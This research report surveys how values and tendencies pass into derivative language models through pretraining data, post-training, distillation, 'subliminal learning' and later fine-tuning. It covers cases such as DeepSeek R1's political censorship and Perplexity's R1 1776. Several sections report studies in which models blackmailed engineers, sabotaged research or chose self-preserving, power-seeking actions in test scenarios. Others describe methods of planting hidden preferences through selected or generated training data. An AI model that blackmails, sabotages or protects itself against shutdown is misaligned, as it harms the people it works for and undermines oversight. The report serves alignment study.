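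The one exception was the team's estimate of how strongly the speaker wants to come across as informative and not just kind, on a scale from 0 to 1. PPO brought all four combinations of model and data to about 0.7, while DPO left Qwen close to 1 and Llama lower. The PPO runs used ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama. Sharing a reward model could explain the convergence. If so, some of Llama's leanings reached the Qwen models without any of Llama's weights. Murthy and colleagues didn't test this. Each run also made only one pass through the data, so longer training might have closed the other gaps too.

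Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds per combination. They then tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring. To test for anchoring, they asked a model to choose an allocation, once neutrally and once after mentioning a figure like 74%, and measured how far its answer shifted.

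Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and training text, so this result can't isolate the effect of the text. But the team found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned on two shared datasets, and those two models have much more similar architectures. A larger problem for this report is that cognitive biases aren't values. A developer's data may cover abortion in depth without covering anchoring, so biases may survive training that would change a stance.

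Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples of the text used to train open models and found a strong correlation between the political stances in that text and those of the models. The correlation already existed in most pretrained models and persisted through post-training. But all the datasets leaned left, so it's hard to tell whether post-training didn't affect the stances or reinforced them with more left-leaning text.

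Some tendencies hardly exist until post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions on prompts containing a cue that could sway the answer. Four of the five pretrained models changed their answers only 0.2–4% as often as the post-trained ones. Their internal activations contained a faint trace of the tendency, and post-training amplified it three- to fivefold. A developer who starts from a purely pretrained model would therefore inherit much less of this sycophancy than one who starts from the same company's assistant.

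### Changing the text a model reads in pretraining

All these comparisons use existing models, which differ in many ways at once. *Alignment Pretraining* avoids this problem by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differ mainly in their training data about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The remaining two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

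The team then gave the models questions with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or to the AI's own goals. The misaligned option was always tempting because it would preserve the AI, gain it resources or help it avoid shutdown. Each question appeared in eight formats, including both orders of the answers.

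Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering reduced this to 31%, and the documents about well-behaved AI reduced it to 9%. The documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. The documents about well-behaved AI also cut the rate from 40% to 6% on questions from sources that the team hadn't used to write those documents, so the model wasn't just repeating specific scenarios.

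All four models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When a system prompt asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on the good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The gap had narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25, so about 70% of it remained. This is only a rough estimate of how much survived post-training, because the earlier tests didn't use that system prompt.

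This is probably the best evidence that a value from pretraining can survive a realistic amount of later training. But the safety data in post-training mostly concerned harmful requests from users, while the tests concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI. Post-training that dealt with those behaviours directly might have closed more of the gap. The tests also consisted of simple choices, and the team could afford only one run of each model.

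The results for the documents about badly behaved AI are harder to explain. After post-training, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text, although it had started out slightly worse. The team suggests that many examples of bad behaviour may help a model represent it clearly, which would make it easier for post-training to target. A pretraining intervention can have one effect before post-training and the opposite effect after it, so measuring a pretrained model isn't always enough to predict how its derivatives will behave.

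Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training worked almost as well as adding them throughout, with a misalignment rate of 15.2% compared with 13.2%. It also used only about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, a tenth as much as adding them throughout.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried something similar on a much smaller scale in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, and the value faded quickly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 synthetic documents that linked concern for animals with good outcomes. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, while a version trained on questions and answers with a similar message scored 40%. After further training on 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction data, the two models scored 48% and 42%. After 5,000 examples, both scored 52%.

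Part of the change comes from the test itself. The second model's score rose from 40% to 52% even though nothing in the extra data was about animals, so the test must partly measure how well a model answers questions. But the first model clearly lost most of what the documents had taught it.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh think the order of training may explain why their result differs from that of *Alignment Pretraining*. They added documents after post-training, whereas *Alignment Pretraining* added them before. Order can't be the whole explanation, because in another experiment they started from the purely pretrained Llama, and supervised fine-tuning still greatly reduced the effect. Scale seems at least as likely an explanation. Their documents came to about 5 million tokens, a hundredth of what even the late version in *Alignment Pretraining* used, and they also trained with LoRA.

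In this experiment, supervised fine-tuning, which has no penalty for moving away from the starting point, erased a value about animals even though the training data didn't mention animals. This is evidence against one hopeful reading of the penalty formula, that a value will survive as long as later training doesn't concern it.

### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer an explanation of why pretraining lasts and later training doesn't. They call it elasticity, and compare a model's training datasets to springs joined end to end. When a force stretches the chain, the stiff springs barely lengthen and the weak ones do most of the stretching. In their account, a dataset's size plays the role of stiffness:

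$$F \propto |\mathcal{D}_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\mathcal{D}_i}\big)$$

$|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$, and the second term is how much further fine-tuning moves the model's behaviour from that dataset. The product of the two is the same for every dataset. If a model had 5 trillion tokens of pretraining and 5 billion of post-training, new fine-tuning would therefore worsen its fit to the post-training data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

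The team derived this by treating the model as a program that compresses all its training data at once. Developers train real models on one dataset after another, and the order can matter a lot, so the spring analogy is more useful for intuition than for predicting how much a particular model will forget.

Their experiments support a weaker claim. In one set, they fine-tuned Llama models in stages, saved a copy after each stage, and trained the copies on each other's answers. The training loss was always lower when a copy was trained toward an earlier stage than toward a later one, although some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). In another set, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe or positive examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe or negative ones. The models given the most examples of the first kind lost that behavior fastest, and then the decline slowed.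 The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

That second set doesn't show whether the models were moving towards their pretrained versions, because unsafe examples push a model towards unsafe answers whether or not pretraining also pulls it that way. A better test is to fine-tune on harmless data and check whether the model still moves towards its pretrained version.

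Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, did this with post-trained Qwen and Llama models and 3,000 ordinary instruction examples. They compared examples that required large changes to the weights with examples that required moderate ones. The large-change examples left both models closer to their pretrained versions. For Llama, the distance (KL divergence) was 0.51, compared with 0.68 for the moderate examples. The large-change examples also damaged safety more. Attempts to get harmful answers from Llama succeeded 3.2% of the time before fine-tuning, 4.9% after the moderate examples and 15.1% after the large-change examples.

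So some harmless data seems to move models back towards pretraining. However, the large-change examples were mostly short-answer tasks, where a post-trained model would normally give a longer reply. Some of the movement may be a return to terse answers, which would be weak evidence about values. These examples also pushed the weights towards the pretrained model in some parts of the final layer, but the correlations were modest (0.18 to 0.41), and the middle layers showed no effect.

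If elasticity holds even roughly, further training changes the values a base model's maker added in post-training more easily than those the model learned in pretraining. A developer who fine-tunes a Qwen assistant on customer-service conversations could weaken Alibaba's choices about which requests to refuse but keep more of the leanings that came from the pretraining text. A single retention figure for both sets of values would then be too high for the first and too low for the second.

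### What earlier fine-tuning leaves behind

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that the outer layer doesn't disappear as completely as a model's answers suggest. They describe each step of supervised fine-tuning as a contest between a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's current state. $S$ is the probability that the model gives the kind of answer its earlier training aimed for, such as a safe one. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force is

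$$F_{\mathrm{rebound}} = -S \sum_i (p_i^+)^2 + (1-S) \sum_i (p_i^-)^2$$

Here $p_i^+$ is the probability that the next token is $i$ given that the finished answer will be safe, and $p_i^-$ is the probability given that it will be unsafe. Like the HHI, the sums of squares are higher when the probability is concentrated in a few tokens.

Suppose both sums are 0.5. A model that is safe 90% of the time has a rebound force of −0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.40, which pushes it towards unsafe answers. A model that is safe 10% of the time has a force of +0.40, which pushes it towards safe answers, and at 50% the force is zero. In this version, the force acts against whichever behaviour is more common and doesn't depend on what the model learned in pretraining. Harmful fine-tuning should then be as easy to undo as safety training. Huang and colleagues found that models they had trained to misbehave did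 recover after a few steps on harmless data.

The formula also implies that repetitive training produces less durable values, because it concentrates probability on a few tokens. The team tested this with four safety datasets, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower datasets lost their safety faster, even when later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

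In a three-stage experiment, the team taught a model a behaviour, trained it in the opposite direction until it scored about the same as before the first stage, and then taught it the original behaviour again. The more surprising result was that the longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the model relearned the behaviour in the third. This happened with safety, with the tone of film reviews, and with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model misbehave much more widely. Elasticity alone doesn't predict this, because models with the same score should be about equally far from their pretrained state, regardless of their earlier training.

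The theory assumes supervised fine-tuning on limited data, in which relationships between training examples stay fairly stable. Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the two forces directly in models of this size, and they don't know whether the theory holds for industrial-scale training. But they observed the faster relearning directly in several models, so that finding doesn't depend on the theory.

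A derivative can pass a test of its values and still keep a trace of its base model's post-training. Suppose a supplier trained an assistant to refuse certain political questions, and a developer fine-tuned it until it answered them as readily as a model without that training. The two models would score the same, but if a later round of training data contained a few refusals, the derivative would probably start refusing sooner than the other model.

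## Do values also pass through the text that models generate?

A model can acquire another model's values by training on its text, even if the two share no weights. General attitudes can pass through text on unrelated subjects. Narrower behaviours, such as refusing questions about one historical event, usually seem to pass only when the training text contains examples of them.

Counts of derivatives don't capture values passed on through generated text. A Llama model fine-tuned on a million answers from Qwen still counts towards Llama's share. The values of closed models can spread this way too, because customers can save the answers even though they can't download the weights.

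### How one model's text trains another

In distillation, developers train a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers to many questions. If they have the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, they can train the student to match those instead, which gives it more information per token. Distillation is attractive because it is cheap. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* explains that copying skills this way costs far less than the reinforcement learning that produced them, and also less than the original pretraining.

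Developers also use models to write general instruction data and to do work that produces no training text. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) note in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that models now filter pretraining text, label which of two answers is better, and judge other models' outputs.

In 2023, Stanford researchers published Alpaca, a dataset of about 52,000 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. Many other developers then fine-tuned their own models on it. The models that Bhatia and colleagues trained on Alpaca learned stances from it, so an OpenAI model's leanings could end up in a derivative of Llama or Qwen without anyone sharing weights or meaning to copy opinions.

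It's hard to say how much of developers' training data was written by models, but some recent synthetic datasets are very large. *MedPsy* (2026) describes small medical models trained on about 10 million synthetic rows, with every long answer written by Baichuan-M3-235B. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs, goes further and replaces pretraining and post-training with a single stage that uses a synthetic dataset built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. It also reports that many frontier laboratories have begun using leading models to make private datasets of this kind. In those cases, the teacher's influence starts in pretraining, and values learned then seem to last longest.

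Keeping post-training data private doesn't fully protect it either. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes prompting an open model until it produced about 930,000 examples resembling its own post-training data. OLMo 2 7B performed about as well after training on these examples as after training on the original data, except on one benchmark. The comparison covered skills, not values, but a dataset that similar to the original probably contains many of the same stances.

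### DeepSeek R1 and its six students

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 is a good test case because it has distinctive political restrictions and DeepSeek distilled it into other companies' models. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts on Chinese political topics that R1 would not answer properly. They kept only prompts that three American models did not flag as unsafe, to exclude questions that most models would refuse.

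R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On these prompts it skipped the reasoning, and in 97.3% of cases it gave a stock answer praising China or its government's position. Asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, for instance, it said that Taiwan had always belonged to China and that reunification would come. In the other 2.7% of cases it refused to answer. On a separate set of 2,880 questions split evenly across 96 sensitive categories, R1 censored every question in 66 of them.

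*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) reports much lower rates. The researchers asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored in the press. Twelve topics (1.9%) produced an error or a blank reply. For another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning discussed the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords. This test would miss a set answer that repeats the official line on Taiwan, because it still contains the word "Taiwan". The errors may have come from a filter on DeepSeek's online service, which a student model couldn't inherit.

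DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to distil R1 into four Qwen models and two Llama models. Naseh and colleagues gave all six the same 10,030 prompts and found that almost none of R1's censorship had carried over. The censorship rates were 0.26% to 0.30% for the Qwen models, and 0.25% and 0.15% for the Llama models, or between 15 and 30 prompts per model. Most of these prompts were about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and in most cases the model wrote some reasoning before refusing.

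The most likely explanation is that the 800,000 samples contained very few censored answers. Naseh and colleagues tested how many a model needs to learn censorship by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's scripted answers about Taiwan. With ten of these answers, the model censored its replies to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. When the researchers instead used ten outright refusals with identical wording, the rate was 98.5%. The model's mathematics and science scores barely fell, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the change. The censorship also spread to other Chinese political topics, and the model began to skip its reasoning on some science questions.

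*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports a similar pattern with teachers trained to refuse whenever a trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while those trained on the teachers' token probabilities could inherit much more.

R1's students could still have inherited its values in subtler ways, despite their low rates of censorship. Naseh and colleagues counted refusals and stock answers, so a student that discussed Taiwan at length but leaned towards Beijing's view would count as uncensored. There is some evidence that distillation from reasoning models changes broader tendencies. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled models showed stereotyping on 10.5% of ordinary prompts, compared with 4.9% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. The distilled models also leaked less private information. But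 this comparison can't separate the effects of the teacher's leanings from those of training on long chains of reasoning. A cleaner experiment would compare students of two teachers that differ only in their values.

### Attitudes in correct science answers

Tang and Yen (2026) ran such an experiment in *Imprinting*. They trained two copies of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios with opposite endings, so that one copy became more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other less willing. On a test in which an AI manager must choose between pursuing its objective and avoiding a risk to humans, the first copy avoided harm 24.9% of the time and the second 56.3%. The two copies scored almost the same on knowledge and reasoning.

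Both teachers then answered science and technology questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, and trained students on the correct answers. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. A Qwen2.5 7B student avoided harm 31.0% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 58.7% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For Granite 4.1 8B, which had different pretraining, the figures were 28.1% and 51.5%. The gaps between students, 28 and 23 percentage points, were nearly as large as the 31-point gap between the teachers.

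The effect was weaker with teachers built on a Mistral model, and one student hardly changed. Refusals of harmful requests showed no consistent link to the teacher. This fits the results for R1, where the students learned to reason like the teacher but mostly didn't learn what to refuse.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* provides similar evidence for political and religious opinions. The team trained pairs of Llama 3.1 8B teachers to agree with opposing groups in American opinion surveys, such as Democrats and Republicans. The teachers then answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary benchmarks, including school mathematics problems. Small Llama, Qwen and OLMo students trained on those answers moved towards their own teacher's side, even on survey questions that the teachers' training hadn't covered, though Qwen moved least.

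To find where in a correct physics answer an attitude could be, Tang and Yen went through each answer token by token, giving both teachers the same preceding text. At about 2% of positions, the teacher that wrote the answer would choose the token that appears there and the other would choose a different one. Most of the tokens at these positions were everyday words, such as "how" and "rather" for one teacher and "outcome" and "hold" for the other. Excluding these positions from training shrank the gap between the two Granite students by 64%, and the gap between the Qwen students by 28%, compared with excluding the same number of random positions. The rest of the signal must be elsewhere in the text.

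Rewriting the answers with another model didn't remove the gap in any of the nine combinations of rewriter and student tested. The rewriter also had its own effect. When Qwen2.5 7B learned from the unmodified teacher's answers, its rate of harm avoidance fell by 14.5 points if a Mistral model had paraphrased them and rose by 18.6 points if Granite had. A developer who paraphrases synthetic data to clean it may therefore just be adding the rewriter's influence to the teacher's.

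Later preference training made the students more careful about harm, but students of the harm-accepting teacher were still less careful than students of the unmodified one. The gap shrank from 14.6 points to 12.8 for Qwen (88% remained) and from 16.6 to 7.0 for Granite (42% remained). Both percentages are within the wide range found for values inherited through weights.

The researchers had trained all of these teachers to have unusually strong leanings. Two commercial assistants probably differ less on most questions, and a student that learns from several teachers would pick up a mixture of their leanings. The experiments are therefore better evidence that attitudes can pass through ordinary answers than of how much passes in a typical project.

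### When the teacher only scores or selects

A model can also influence another without writing any of its training text. Tang and Yen had students answer questions themselves while a teacher scored each token they produced. Qwen students avoided harm 28.4% of the time when the harm-accepting teacher scored them and 35.8% when the harm-avoiding teacher did. For Granite students, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%. These gaps are about a third as large as those from training on the teachers' text, although the two experiments used different questions.

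A typical AI judge provides much less information than this, because it only picks the better of two finished answers. But enough picks can add up. In a method called logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues studied, a model chooses examples from an existing collection of preference pairs. For a prompt $p$ with preferred answer $r^+$ and rejected answer $r^-$, the model scores the pair twice, with and without a system prompt $s$ such as "You really love owls":

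$$w = \left[\log \frac{\pi(r^+|p,s)}{\pi(r^-|p,s)}\right] - \left[\log \frac{\pi(r^+|p)}{\pi(r^-|p)}\right]$$

Suppose the model is twice as likely to give the preferred answer as the rejected one without the owl prompt, and three times as likely with it. The score is then $\log 3 - \log 2 \approx 0.41$. A pair whose ratio doesn't change scores zero. Students trained with DPO on the highest-scoring pairs mentioned owls more often, even when the pairs came from public forums such as Stack Exchange.

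This is a deliberate attempt to plant a preference. Ordinary judges don't select data to fit a hidden prompt, but one with a consistent leaning would also favour some pairs over others. The Llama-based reward model that may have pulled Murthy and colleagues' Qwen models towards Llama's values could be an unintended example.

In Feng and colleagues' experiments, raising the penalty $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 made the student pick up more of the hidden preference. This complicates the earlier account of preference training, in which a higher penalty should help to preserve the base model's values. Feng and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the student less likely to memorise individual examples and more likely to learn a simple change that explains many of them at once, such as a preference for owls.

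### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from one model to another through lists of numbers with no apparent meaning, and named this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A system prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues thousands of random number sequences. The researchers delete every reply that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers. They fine-tune another model, the student, on the rest without the cat prompt, and ask it in 50 different ways to name its favourite animal. Some students then answer "cat" far more often than before.

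Cloud and colleagues found this in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and, less reliably, in Qwen2.5 7B. The effect didn't appear when the teacher and student had different base models. Their explanation is that every weight in a model affects many outputs at once. The cat prompt slightly changes how likely the teacher is to generate each number, in a way that depends on its particular weights. If the student starts with the same weights, the easiest way to reproduce those changes also makes it more likely to say "cat". In a model with different weights, learning the same numbers doesn't have this effect.

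Later work mostly supports this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) looked for a direction in a model's internal activations that has roughly the same effect as the teacher's prompt. Adding this direction to a model's activations helped it predict biased text most reliably when that same model had written the text. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions. A student with the same base, trained on those answers, improved from about 27% to as much as 59.8% at counting letters. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron instead scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control, although it could reach 80.9% when trained directly on that task.

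However, transfer through numbers alone is also possible between models without a shared base, though the effect is usually tiny. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested many pairs of small Pythia models and compared the students with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student had the same base, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did. When the two had different initial weights and were pretrained on data in a different order, 19% did. Among the students that exceeded every control, the typical increase over the matching control was 35.3 percentage points with a shared base and 0.8 points without one.

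### Is it only a side effect of LoRA?

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is a fragile product of LoRA. This method replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices, $\alpha$ scales the change, and the rank $r$ limits how complicated it can be. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, LoRA trains only 65,536.

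Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 examples per animal. The effect was strongest at middling LoRA ranks and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. Before training, the model named the wolf 8.9% of the time. After training with Qwen's default system prompt on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it named the wolf 50.4% of the time under the same prompt, but only 12.9% with no system prompt. Switching off the LoRA addition at just the word "Qwen" in the default prompt removed most of the effect.

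Feng and colleagues soon overturned the part of this argument about LoRA. In November 2026, they pointed out that low ranks need higher learning rates and that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait best. After training on 25,800 examples from a teacher model that favored cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly with 500,000 different examples, but repeating a small dataset many times was much less effective. Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full fine-tuning, in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

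Even if the effect had been limited to LoRA, it would still have been a concern, because most of Qwen's public derivatives come from LoRA or similar methods. Half a million examples is also not an unusual amount of synthetic data, since DeepSeek used 800,000 to distil R1.

The finding about prompts is more reassuring, and Feng and colleagues don't overturn it, because they tested their student models under the same default prompt as in training. If a company writes its own system prompt, its model may lose most of a trait that passed through numbers, but the models of hobbyists who keep the default prompt would not.

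The need for a closely related base matters more in practice. If a developer fine-tunes a Llama model on text from a Qwen teacher, very little should pass through patterns as faint as those in the number lists. The risk is greater when one team fine-tunes a popular Qwen model and publishes its answers, and another team trains a fresh copy of the same Qwen model on those answers. Qwen's large share of derivatives makes such matches more likely.

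Developers don't usually train on lists of random numbers, though, and natural text can also carry values between unrelated models. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher with a hidden preference for the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan answers ordinary Alpaca instructions, and a filter removes every answer that seems to refer to the preference. Students built on a different base model can still pick it up. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that subtle traces of the preference remained in the text, and that people and AI judges could often spot them. The science answers in Tang and Yen's study also changed models from other families, but the students were trained with LoRA, so it's still unknown how well full fine-tuning would transmit the same attitude.

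## How easily can a downstream developer replace inherited values?

A developer can usually change a model's stance on a particular topic with tens of thousands of training examples, and sometimes with far fewer. Broader priorities are harder to change, and harder to check afterwards. But most developers probably fine-tune a model to make it better at some job, not to change its stances or priorities. Whether its values shift then depends on what else is in their training data.

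### How fast a stance can move

Bhatia and colleagues tracked stances during the fine-tuning of four pretrained models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They retrained all the weights and gave the models the same 550 prompts on 11 topics at regular intervals. For each stance $s$ on a topic $T$, they calculated the drift, which is the model's value at the end of training minus its value at the start:

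$$M_s(T) = V_s^{\mathrm{end}}(T) - V_s^{\mathrm{start}}(T)$$

They also recorded how much of the training had passed before the stance came close to its highest or lowest point.

One of the two datasets, WildChat, consists of real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The smaller Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 during training on WildChat, and was close to its peak within about 9% of the training. The team made three passes through 255,751 examples, so the model had seen roughly 69,000 examples by then, less than a third of the dataset.

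When the team trained the same model on Alpaca instead, neutrality rose by only 0.01 and support for immigration rose by 0.15. The Qwen models moved in the same directions. The models had largely picked up the mix of stances in their training data. When the team classified the examples in each dataset that resembled the test prompts, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

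The models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning didn't fall, so a developer could make the change without making a model less capable. The choice of judge made little difference, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gave the same label to 93% of 25,000 answers.

However, all four models had only been pretrained, so some of the early jump may come from the models first learning to reply like assistants. The same data might change a finished assistant's stances more slowly, because its developer has already trained them into it.

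### Why ordinary preference data changes less

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models with three preference optimisation methods, PPO, DPO and SimPO, which is similar to DPO but doesn't use a reference model. They used two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The models' stances mostly stayed close to where fine-tuning had left them. On abortion, for example, no stance moved by more than 0.13 with UltraFeedback.

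The team understates the effect on some topics by describing it as minimal. With UltraFeedback, support on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO. Both increases are larger than the 0.15 that Alpaca added on immigration.

Still, it makes sense that this data had less effect, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets differ mainly in length, tone and style, and take nearly the same stances. Suppose 40 of 100 preferred answers and 38 of 100 rejected ones support immigration. Training makes the first 40 more likely and the other 38 less likely, so the effects on the model's stance almost cancel out. If all the preferred answers supported immigration and all the rejected ones opposed it, every pair would train the model to support immigration.

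The team built a dataset like that to test its effect. For each of 9,453 prompts, a large Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting answer was marked as preferred in one version of the data, and the opposing answer in the other.

When the data favoured support for immigration, DPO produced a drift of 0.53 towards support in the smaller Llama model, SimPO produced 0.15, and PPO produced none. When the data favoured opposition, DPO moved the model towards it, but opposition didn't become its main stance. The fine-tuned model had rarely opposed immigration, and preference training multiplies the probabilities a model already has. If training makes the odds of an answer ten times as high, an answer that started at 50% rises to 91%, but one that started at 5% reaches only about 34%.

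The strength of the penalty, $\beta$, also mattered. With PPO, a smaller $\beta$ moved stances further, as the formula for preference training predicts. With DPO, the team reports that a smaller $\beta$ instead kept the model closer to its starting point, possibly because the runs stopped well short of the balance that the formula describes. A developer who wants to keep or remove a stance should therefore measure it after training rather than rely on the choice of $\beta$.

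Deleting unwanted examples seems less reliable than adding examples of the stance a developer wants. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three traits that Google's Gemini has after supervised fine-tuning but other models lack: expressing negative emotion, getting confused about the date, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. Filtering the fine-tuning data often worked surprisingly poorly. For date confusion and blackmail, they found small sets of prompts where replacing the answers with another teacher model's answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. Negative emotion depended less on which teacher model wrote the answers.

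The researchers don't know which features of the data carry the traits. When an example is deleted, the model may still generalise to similar cases from the same teacher's other answers, whereas a replacement gives it something else to learn. Whether or not this explanation is right, a developer who fine-tunes on another model's answers can't count on removing that model's leanings by deleting the examples that look wrong.

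### R1 1776, a deliberate replacement

DeepSeek's R1 gave scripted or evasive answers to many questions about Chinese politics. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer them.

TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release* lists the steps Perplexity took to retrain R1. The company identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors and built a classifier to recognise prompts on those topics in several languages. It used the classifier to collect 40,000 prompts from users who had consented, then trained R1 on this dataset with Nvidia's NeMo 2.0 software.

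In an example from the trade publication eWeek, the original R1 and R1 1776 were asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original R1 avoided the question and restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 wrote a financial analysis, which included the risk that China would retaliate with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

Perplexity's model card for *R1 1776* describes a test set of more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges rated how likely a model was to evade each question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity says the retrained model answers these questions factually and still reasons well.

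Perplexity used about a sixth as many examples as WildChat contains, which is fairly few for post-training. Putting censorship into a model can take far fewer, since Naseh and colleagues needed only ten scripted answers to make a small Qwen model censor most questions about Taiwan. The two tasks aren't equivalent, because Perplexity had to cover hundreds of topics in many languages, and it may have used more data than it needed. But it also had a search service whose users were already asking the relevant questions, an advantage few developers share.

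These are Perplexity's own tests, and they measure evasion, so a model that answers frankly passes whichever side it takes. R1 might also lean one way on subjects it discusses freely, such as how far the state should direct the economy, and retraining on 300 censored topics wouldn't necessarily change that. An outside tester could compare R1 and R1 1776 on political questions that have nothing to do with China. If the answers matched, Perplexity would have removed the restrictions and left R1's other political leanings in place.

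The tests also don't show whether the restrictions would come back easily under later training, though Huang and colleagues' relearning experiments suggest they might. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the new data is harmless.

### Does the change reach beyond the training examples?

A developer can't write examples for every situation, so the change in values has to generalise. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. In fictional scenarios where misconduct would help them reach a goal or avoid being shut down, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

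The team first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well in scenarios similar to the test. This only reduced the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% when the team used nearly three times as much of this data. But training on scenarios so close to the test brought little benefit on a broader automated audit.

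Transcripts in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude only gave advice did better. The team had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well on the original test as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the resulting model did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. Without the rewriting step, the rate of misconduct was 19%. So the quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered far more than the amount of data or its similarity to the test.

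Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining where its later training is sparse. In their account, Claude treated the test scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in such stories often do. Part of the evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. The safety training was tied partly to the character called Claude, and it carried over less when the model played another character.

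This could matter for derivatives, because companies often give their assistants new names. If open models behave the same way, a developer who turns a Qwen assistant into a bank's "Penny" might lose some of the values that Alibaba added in post-training, even before doing any training. The values from pretraining would be less affected, since they don't depend on the character in the same way. This is speculative, but it would be easy to test by changing the name in the prompt.

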